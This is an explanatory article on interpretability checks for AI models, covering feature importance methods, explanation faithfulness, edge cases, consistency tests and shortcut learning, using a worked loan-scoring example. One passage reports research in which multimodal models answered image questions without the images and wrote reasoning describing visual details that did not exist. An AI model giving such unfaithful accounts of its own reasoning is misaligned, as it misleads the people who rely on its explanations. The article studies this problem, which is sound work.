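# Practical interpretability checks for AI systems: feature importance, explanation quality, edge cases and consistency across inputs

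## What the checks examine

An interpretability check tests what an AI system's outputs depend on, or whether an explanation of those outputs is true. It complements an accuracy test, which only measures how often the outputs are right. A team that can run a model on inputs it chooses can make four such checks, mostly without seeing the model's inner workings. The team can measure which parts of the input affect the output, test an explanation against the model's behaviour, try the model on rare or unfamiliar inputs, and compare its outputs for related inputs.

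The same terms apply to models that work on tables, text and images. A *feature* is one part of a model's input, such as a column in a table, a word in a sentence or a region of a picture. The *score* is the number a model produces before a rule turns it into a decision. For example, a spam filter might compute the probability that a message is spam and block every message that scores above 0.9.

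### A loan model with eight possible applicants

Suppose a lender describes each applicant by three yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: low income (L), recent missed payments (M) and an address in a flagged postcode (Z). The model's risk score is

10 + 10L + 30M + 20Z + 20MZ

and the model declines anyone who scores 60 or more. The last term adds its 20 points only for applicants who have both missed payments and a flagged postcode. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant, so the model's whole behaviour fits in a small table.

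| L | M | Z | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 80 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | decline |

The model declines exactly those applicants who have missed payments and live in a flagged postcode. Low income always adds 10 points to the score but never changes the decision. An explanation of whether income matters is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the score or the decision.

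The applicant with L = M = Z = 1 scores 90. Measuring how much each feature contributed to that score requires a *reference input*, or baseline, to compare it with. Here the reference input is the applicant with all three features at 0, who scores 10, which leaves 80 points to account for. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution. It is *local* if it concerns one output, such as this applicant's score, and *global* if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. A global attribution depends on who applies as well as on the formula. If nobody from a flagged postcode ever applied, Z would contribute nothing to the lender's actual decisions.

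*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit denials. The procedure takes the difference between the denied applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, divides it among groups of related features, and lists the groups that contributed most as the reasons in the letter to the applicant.

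### How an accurate model can rely on the wrong evidence

In the usual accuracy test, developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and count its correct answers on the part they set aside. The test data therefore resemble the training data. If an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data, it will also do so in the test data, and a model that uses it will pass.

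Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules fitted the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures could not have told them apart. A *shortcut* is a feature, like position here, that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use.

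Models learn shortcuts in practical applications as well as in toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), includes a factory case in which a model predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from production speed, although quality depended on the force applied to the metal.

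Cleaner data would reduce the problem but not remove it. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data but behaved differently on specially designed tests. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

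This could happen with the loan model if every past applicant with missed payments also lived in a flagged postcode. A second model that declines on missed payments alone would then make the same decision as the loan model for every past applicant, so the two would score the same on any test drawn from those records. Their decisions would first differ for a new applicant with missed payments and an unflagged postcode, whom the second model would decline and the loan model would approve.

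A model that takes both images and text can score well on a visual benchmark without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks and left out the images without mentioning it. The models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy. The researchers then trained a fairly small, 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat the radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10 per cent on average.

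In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on six sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Their panel of open models averaged 62.63 per cent accuracy with everything supplied, 53.96 per cent without the image, and 29.71 per cent with only the answer options. The wording of the options reveals some answers. When the researchers edited 306 questions so that the right option no longer stood out by its length and detail, accuracy fell by 6.58 points.

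Wang and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that these models ignore images. A patient's history is legitimate evidence, and a good doctor could answer some of the questions from the text alone. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) partly addresses this objection by using 175 questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Most of the models still scored well above chance without it. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored 3.4 per cent because it frequently refused to answer. Refusing was the sensible response, but it gave GPT-4o the lowest accuracy of the models tested.

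### The four checks

**Which features matter?** This check takes a model and one or more inputs and returns an attribution. For the applicant who scores 90, low income accounts for 10 of the 80 points, missed payments (M) for 30 and the postcode (Z) for 20. The remaining 20 arise only when M and Z occur together. The formula does not determine how to divide these 20 points, and attribution methods differ in how they do it. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, would give M and Z 10 points each.

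**Is the explanation faithful?** Suppose the lender tells the same applicant that low income caused the decision. This explanation is plausible, but a single run of the model shows it is wrong. With L set to 0 and the other inputs unchanged, the score is 80 and the model still declines.

**What happens on edge cases?** An *edge case* is a valid but rare or extreme input, or one near a boundary where the correct behaviour changes. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are a related problem, and the right response to them may be to give no answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. Missing entries also cause problems. If the lender's software stores a blank postcode as 0, an applicant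 with missed payments and adequate income who lives in a flagged area scores 40 instead of 80, and the model approves the application.

Consistency checks test whether related inputs get compatible outputs. For example, two loan applicants might both have low incomes and missed payments, and differ only in postcode. The one who scores 50 gets the loan, while the one who scores 90 is refused. Whether this is a fault depends on a rule from outside the model. If the lender's policy is that an address must never change a decision, this pair is enough to prove a violation, even if nobody knows whether either applicant would have repaid.

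D'Amour and colleagues use tests close to the edge-case and consistency checks. They measure accuracy within subgroups of the data, or on data that differ from the training set in a known way. They also modify single inputs and look for unexpected changes in the output. Comparing each original input with its modified version can reveal patterns hidden by an average over a large altered dataset.

### Testing the model and testing the explanation

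Edge cases and related inputs test the model, while the faithfulness check tests an explanation of the model, and passing one kind of test implies nothing about the other. As Phillips and colleagues write, "Explanation accuracy is a distinct concept from decision accuracy." If the applicant who scored 90 would have repaid the loan, the decision was wrong, but the explanation "missed payments together with a flagged postcode" is still a true account of it, and very useful to whoever has to repair the model. A correct decision with a false explanation is harder to notice because nobody complains about the result.

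Feature importance checks involve both the model and the explanation. They are used to learn which inputs affect the model's output, but the importance list is itself an explanation and may be wrong. If Z, the postcode, is at the bottom of the list, a team can conclude that it hardly matters to the model only if the list is faithful. Otherwise, the ranking reflects the method that produced the list.

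### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, will assume the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

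Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who don't know how the model works can only report whether the explanation convinces them, and those who do know wouldn't need it. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Asadi and colleagues found a related problem in real models. When the models answered without an image, their written reasoning described visual details that did not exist, and it read no differently from reasoning about a real image.

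Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model. In practice, an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its intended use, given the model and the kind of input.

Even then, one has to decide what the explanation claims. The statement "the model declined this applicant because of missed payments" is true if it means that the model would have approved the applicant without them, since setting M to 0 lowers the score from 90 to 40. It is false if it means that missed payments were enough for a decline, since an applicant with only missed payments also scores 40. Shanklin and colleagues prove that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite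 orders, and they attribute much of the disagreement to unstated choices of this kind. They think the intended use has to determine the choice. In US consumer lending, for example, the official interpretation of the credit rules requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor scored, and forbids leaving out a principal one. A letter that cited only low income would omit both factors that decided the case.

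### What decides whether an output is right

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a term software engineers have used since the late 1970s. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. In an accuracy test, the oracle is the set of known answers. For the pair of applicants who differ only in postcode, it is the lender's policy, a partial oracle that can be used to judge the two outputs together without knowing the right answer for either. The paper notes that where no label or rule is available, the last resort is to have a person judge the output.

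Oracles get harder to find as systems do more open-ended work. An AI agent, a language model that takes actions with software tools, can respond to one request in several acceptable ways, so a test that compares its output with a single expected answer will reject good work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty in testing agents. Engineers increasingly use language models to write the oracle or to judge the output directly, and a literature review, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), covers both uses. Using a model as the judge saves labour, but somebody still has to check its verdicts.

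If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, human judgment cannot be the last resort for testing explanations, so an explanation has to be checked against the model it explains. Sometimes this check can be exact. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests a language model that answers questions about a formal decision problem. It compares those answers with the results of a model checker, a program that computes the exact value of each available action. The eight rows of the loan table provide the same kind of exact reference for the loan model. Most real models have far too many possible inputs for such a table, so a faithfulness test has to use a sample of them.

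### Explanation methods as diagnostic tools

These points suggest choosing an explanation method for a stated purpose, as one would a diagnostic instrument, and not expecting any one method to make a model "understood". A lender writing to a declined applicant needs a local attribution that compares the applicant with someone the model approved. An auditor who suspects that postcodes decide cases would do better with matched pairs of applicants. A developer who wants to know whether the model has learned a shortcut may need a global attribution first and altered inputs afterwards. An attribution can describe the model correctly and still not help a developer find a bug, so a team should test for usefulness separately. For example, it could plant a known fault in a model and see whether people who have the explanation find it more often than people who do not. A simpler tool may be enough,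 as with the loan model, where the table works better than any explanation method.

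## How feature importance scores are computed

Most importance methods measure how a model's output changes when a feature's information is removed. Few models accept missing values, so each method has to substitute something, and the choice of substitute affects the score. Permutation importance gives one number per feature for a whole dataset. Shapley values, LIME and the two gradient methods described below explain one output at a time.

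### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs after someone scrambles one column of the data. The tester computes the model's average error on labelled data, shuffles the values in one column among the rows, and computes the error again. The column still holds the same mix of values, but they no longer carry any information about the right answer. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result *model reliance* and define it as a ratio:

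reliance = error with the column scrambled ÷ original error

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error. Values below 1 can occur if the model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one, because scrambling it then reduces the error.

Suppose the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common and the loan model decides correctly for seven of them. It wrongly approves the eighth, applicants with low income, missed payments and an unflagged postcode, who fail to repay. The original error rate is therefore 1/8. Scrambling the postcodes doesn't affect decisions for applicants without missed payments, since the model always approves them. The other half are now equally likely to be approved or rejected, so the model gets half of those decisions wrong and the overall error rate rises to 1/4. Reliance on the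 postcode is 1/4 divided by 1/8, or 2. The same calculation gives 3 for missed payments and 1 for low income.

Low income predicts default in this population, because two of the four low-income kinds fail to repay, compared with one of the other four. The model's reliance on low income is still 1, because its decisions never depend on that feature. Permutation importance describes a particular model, and a feature that the model does not use may still matter to the outcome.

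Equally accurate models can rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type whose expected error is within a set margin of a benchmark. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends this to all features at once by recording how much each of these models relies on every feature. Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They could not run COMPAS itself, so they studied models that predict its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in those scores. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one of the models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

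### Shapley values and SHAP

One way to divide a score among its features is to start from the reference input, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the score. These changes depend on the order of the switches. For the loan applicant who scores 90, missed payments add 30 points if they are switched before the postcode and 50 if they are switched after it. A feature's *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, is its average contribution over all possible orders.

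| Order of switching | L | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, Z | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| L, Z, M | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| M, L, Z | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| M, Z, L | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Z, L, M | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Z, M, L | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| **Average** | **10** | **40** | **30** |

The averages sum to the 80 points to be explained. With d features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

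The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The *value function* v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The factorial term is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule under which the contributions sum to the total, interchangeable features get equal amounts, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved a similar result for explanations that consist of a constant plus one number per feature, and called the resulting values SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). One of their conditions is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's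 contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the proof takes the value function as given. It therefore does not settle what the model's output should be when a feature is absent, and most of the practical difficulty is in deciding this.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset. Three features have 8 subsets, but 20 have more than a million. One remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. Another is KernelSHAP, with which Lundberg and Lee turned the problem into a regression. It fits a constant plus one number per feature to the model's outputs for many subsets, and gives a subset containing k of the d features the weight

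(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. In the loan example the six subsets with one or two features all have weight 1/3. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, which forces the fit to match the scores 10 and 90 exactly. The regression then gives 10, 40 and 30 again. For models built from decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP exploits the tree structure to compute exact values quickly.

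### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model near one input with a much simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many copies of the input with some features switched off and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula g to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The fit minimises

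Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²  with  π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f is the model, x the original input, z an altered copy of x, and D a measure of the distance between them. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The user also limits the number of features in the formula so that a person can read it. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

For the loan applicant, the result depends on the width of the neighbourhood. A fit that weights all eight rows equally gives 5 + 10L + 40M + 30Z. Its coefficients match the Shapley values, but it puts the applicant's score at 85 instead of 90. A fit to only the applicant and the three copies that each have one feature switched off gives coefficients of 10, 50 and 40 for L, M and Z. The loan model doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right. KernelSHAP is essentially LIME with weights chosen so that the coefficients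 are the Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues note two limits of this method. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will be faithful, though the program can report how badly the formula fits the altered copies. The features may also be unable to describe what the model does. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so no list of important patches would explain it.

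### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks offer a cheaper way to compute importance. The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, and the software that trains networks already computes it. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

attribution of i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

To apply this to the loan model, suppose the formula accepts values between 0 and 1. At L = M = Z = 1, the gradients are 10 for L, 30 + 20Z = 50 for M, and 20 + 20M = 40 for Z. They sum to 100, which is 20 more than the 80 points to explain, because the gradients for M and Z each include the whole 20-point interaction.

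The gradient also misses effects that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x:

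attribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Half of the line from 0 to 2 has gradient 1 and the other half has gradient 0, so the feature gets 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In the loan example, all three features equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for M is 30 + 20α, which averages 40, and the gradient for Z is 20 + 20α, which averages 30. With 10 for L, the attributions again sum to 80. For the usual kinds of network, Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to the full change in the output, a property called *completeness*. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, so developers should check that the attributions add up to the right total and use more steps if they do not.

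Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here because both split the product MZ evenly, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

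For yes/no features, Integrated Gradients also depends on inputs that no applicant can have. Replacing 20MZ with 20M²Z in the loan formula would leave all eight scores and the Shapley values unchanged. But Integrated Gradients would then give about 43.3 to M and 26.7 to Z, because the two formulas differ between 0 and 1.

### Access, cost and purpose

The methods also differ in what a tester must have and in how often the model must run.

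| Method | What the tester needs | Runs of the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Outputs and labelled data | One pass over the data for each feature and shuffle | How much does accuracy depend on this feature? |
| Shapley values | Outputs and a reference | 2ᵈ if exact, fewer with sampling | How much does each feature add, averaged over all orders? |
| LIME | Outputs and a way to alter the input | One per altered copy, often thousands | Which simple formula best imitates the model near this input? |
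| Gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | How strongly does the output respond to small changes here? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients and a reference | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | How much does each feature add if all move together? |

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) timed four of these methods on small neural networks with 20 input features and a test set of 1,000 rows. Gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds for the whole set, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps about 2 seconds, LIME with 1,000 altered copies per row about 15 seconds, and a version of SHAP for neural networks about 33 seconds. Katakam was promoting his own faster method, and the times depend heavily on the settings, but even the slowest method is practical for a table of this size. Large inputs can take much longer. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop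 to explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees, but around 10 minutes for one prediction by an image network.

Gradient methods can't be used on a model that a team can reach only through an outside company's interface. Even with full access, they are useless for explaining a bare yes/no decision. The loan model's decision stays constant until the score reaches 60 and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shapley values still work. If decline is 1 and approve is 0, the decision equals M × Z, and the Shapley values relative to the all-zero reference are ½ for M, ½ for Z and 0 for L.

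### The choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. These choices are usually software defaults, and users may never see them.

A feature's attribution depends on the reference, the case used for comparison. Suppose the lender compares the applicant who scores 90 with someone who scores 40 because they have missed payments but neither low income nor a flagged postcode. Of the 50-point difference, low income (L) gets 10 points, the flagged postcode (Z) gets 40, and missed payments (M) get none because both people have them. The postcode has overtaken missed payments as the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both attributions are correct,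 but they use different comparisons, so a letter to the applicant should say which one it uses.

The path is the route from the reference to the input. Changing M completely before Z gives M 30 points and Z 40, while changing them together gives M 40 and Z 30. Every path accounts for the same 80 points. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line because no other single-path method always treats interchangeable features equally.

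The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count and how much weight each one gets. LIME's kernel width affects this weighting, and in the loan example, changing the width can raise the importance score for missed payments from 40 to 50.

Some methods pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, following a conservation rule that keeps the total constant. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the output and a reference output. The scores from both methods depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that produce identical outputs for every input and showed that each method gives the two networks different attributions. An auditor who cares only about the model's behaviour should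 probably avoid such methods.

The value function, which decides what "absent" means, causes the most trouble in practice.

### Correlated features

An absent feature can take a fixed reference value, as in the loan calculations so far, or it can vary over the values that real people have. There are two common ways to do this:

- The *marginal* value function draws the absent features from the population without regard to the features that are present: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest).
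- The *conditional* value function averages the model's output over people who share the known features: v(S) = average of f(X) given X_S = x_S.

The two versions agree when the features are independent. If the features are correlated, the marginal version can create impossible inputs. For example, a lender's model might use age and years in employment, and the lender might want to explain the score of a 22-year-old. If the calculation keeps her age and draws years in employment from the population, some of the inputs will describe a 22-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The training data included no such person, so the model's score for that input may be meaningless. Permutation importance has the same problem, since shuffling the age column produces the same impossible combinations.

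The conditional version avoids impossible people but has a different problem. Suppose that in one town missed payments and flagged postcodes always occur together, that half of all applicants have both, and that half have low income, independently of the other two. The average score is 50, so the applicant who scores 90 is 40 points above it. A second model, with the score 10 + 10L + 70M, does not use the postcode but gives every real applicant in this town the same score as the loan model. The Shapley values are as follows.

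| Calculation | L | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model, marginal | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Second model, marginal | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| Either model, conditional | 5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The conditional calculation credits the postcode with 17.5 points even in the model that doesn't use it, because an applicant's postcode reveals whether they missed payments. Only the marginal calculation distinguishes the two models, but it requires scoring people with missed payments and an unflagged postcode, and the town has no such people.

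Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal one tests the model where no data exist. The conditional version is also harder to compute, because it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another.

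The marginal version seems the better default for checking what a model uses. A score of 17.5 points for a feature that the model ignores would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model uses the postcode. The auditor should still look at some of the combined inputs and discount the result if many of them are absurd. A program that reports SHAP values may compute either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average but approximate it by assuming independent features, which yields the marginal one. TreeSHAP offers a marginal option and another that estimates conditional averages from the trees.

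### Images and text

The same formulas apply to images and text once someone has decided what counts as a feature and how to remove it. A photograph has too many pixels to compute a Shapley value for each one, and a single pixel means little to a person. LIME therefore divides the picture into *super-pixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys some of them out. *Occlusion*, a simpler method, covers one patch at a time and records how much the score falls. Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, uses gradients to combine the patterns detected by a late layer into a coarse heat map. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it does not divide the score into parts that add up.

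For images, Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels, usually against a black reference image. Sundararajan and colleagues used it on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, so they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. They chose black because it shows no object. However, a black pixel in the photograph equals its reference, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the pixel's attribution is zero, however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

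With text, LIME deletes words, which can leave a sentence that nobody would write. Integrated Gradients cannot move gradually from one word to another, so it works on the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a word in the network. The usual reference is an embedding of all zeros. It matches no actual word, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They tried Integrated Gradients on a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, and attributed the probability of each German word to the English ones. Most of the credit for "Morgen" went to "morning". The calculation took 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear.

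A translation system produces many outputs, so the tester has to choose which probability to explain. The problem is worse for language models that write long answers. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for these models as largely unsolved, because the same prompt can produce different answers, gradients require a lot of computation for very large models, and it is unclear whether the features should be word fragments, phrases or whole documents. Many language models compute *attention weights*, which control how much information passes between positions in a text. These weights are an incomplete measure of importance because information can also reach the output by other routes.

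### Attributions and causes

The Shapley value of 40 for missed payments is an average over orders, including those in which missed payments are switched on before the postcode. It can therefore differ from the change in the applicant's score when missed payments are removed. Setting M to 0 lowers the score from 90 to 40, a fall of 50. The simplest way to find out how a different input would change the output is to run the model on that input.

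Editing a feature in an applicant's record shows only how the model responds to the edited record, whereas a real change in her circumstances may alter several features at once. If she moves to an unflagged postcode, she may have to pay a higher rent and then miss more payments. The model's formula also cannot show whether moving would make her more likely to repay, because the postcode may have predicted default in past records only because it was correlated with other causes.

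Sarpong and Commey found published papers interpreting attributions as the effect of raising a feature by one unit, or as evidence of what matters most in the underlying phenomenon. Both interpretations require strong assumptions about how the data arose. A lender that wants to advise applicants on how to reduce their risk of default needs evidence about what causes default, such as a trial or an explicit causal model, in addition to any attribution.

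## Reviewing important features for leaks, shortcuts and proxies

An attribution can show that a lender's model uses postcodes, but not whether it should. Answering that takes knowledge of lending, of the law and of how the data came about. A review of important features therefore combines the scores with expert judgment, in four steps:

1. Before anyone computes a score, domain experts write down which features should matter and in which direction.
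2. The team computes global and local scores and compares them with the list.
3. For each surprise, the team decides whether the likeliest explanation is a leak, a shortcut, a proxy or a real finding.
4. The team tests that explanation by altering the feature or by retraining the model without it.

### Writing down expectations first

The experts write their list first because people can find a reason for almost any result once they have seen it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia and noticed that the predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Both ideas are plausible, but they acknowledged that the second jump may be an artefact and proposed retraining on another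 sample to see whether it persists.

For the loan model, experts might write in the list that low income should raise the risk a little, missed payments should raise it a lot, and the postcode should not affect the decision. They should also record when each value becomes available and who enters it. They can add suspects too, which are things that should not matter but might, such as the scanner type or text printed on an X-ray.

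For images, a reviewer can specify the region where the important features should be. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each object. They divided the average attribution per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio means the model relies on the surroundings. One of their models recognised boats mainly by the water.

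### Sorting the surprises

In the population used earlier for permutation importance, the loan model's reliance is 3 for missed payments, 2 for the postcode and 1 for low income. For the applicant who scores 90, the Shapley values are 40, 30 and 10, in the same order. Low income ranks last, which fits the experts' list. The postcode's second place on both measures is surprising because it should not affect the decision.

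| Possible explanation | Question to ask | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Will this value exist when the model has to predict? | Rebuild the records as they stood at that moment |
| Shortcut | Will the pattern hold at another site or in another year? | Add, remove or move the feature; try data from elsewhere |
| Proxy | Does the feature stand in for something the model should not use? | Check what the feature predicts; retrain without it and compare decisions |
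| Real finding | Is there a lasting cause that the model may properly use? | Look for the pattern in fresh data |

The postcode flag could belong in any row. It is a leak if the lender flagged postcodes by counting defaults on the same loans it later used for training. It is a shortcut if the defaults followed a factory closure whose effects have since passed. It may be a proxy for ethnicity if the flagged postcodes are mostly home to an ethnic minority. It could also be a real finding if, for some lasting reason, people there default more often than others with the same income and payment record.

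Changing Z and rerunning the model shows that the model uses the postcode, but it doesn't help to choose between the four explanations. For that, the lender needs the date it flagged each postcode, default rates from later years, and census data on who lives there.

### Leaks from the future

A leak is information in the training data that the model will not have when it has to make a prediction. Hospital billing codes are one example. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) examines models that use these codes to predict whether a patient will die during the same hospital stay. Staff can revise the codes during the stay and finalise them only after discharge. In the paper's hypothetical case, a patient arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Only the abdominal pain would be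 available to a real system on the first day. A model tested on the finished record also has the codes for shock and cardiac arrest, so its accuracy looks far better than it would be on the ward.

A written list with a "when available" column would catch this before anyone trained a model. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) warns that coders typically enter diagnoses after discharge, for reimbursement, and without recording when doctors made them. Researchers still use these codes for prediction. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), for example, predicts hospital deaths from each admission's diagnosis and procedure codes. It was meant to study how data change over the years, so the leak may matter less than it would in a bedside tool.

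Changing a code and rerunning the model would show only that the model uses that code. Retraining without the codes shows how much of the accuracy came from them. Rebuilding each record as it stood at the time of prediction takes more work but is a fairer test, because some codes may be available by then.

### Shortcuts in photographs and X-rays

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A deep neural network and a model using an older technique called Fisher vectors recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.60 and 80.45 per cent respectively. The researchers made heatmaps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation. The neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's were brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the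 horse pictures had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

To test their suspicion, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the model labelled it a horse.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. Using it, they found that the neural network also used a shortcut. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network partly recognised aeroplane pictures by their padding, which was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

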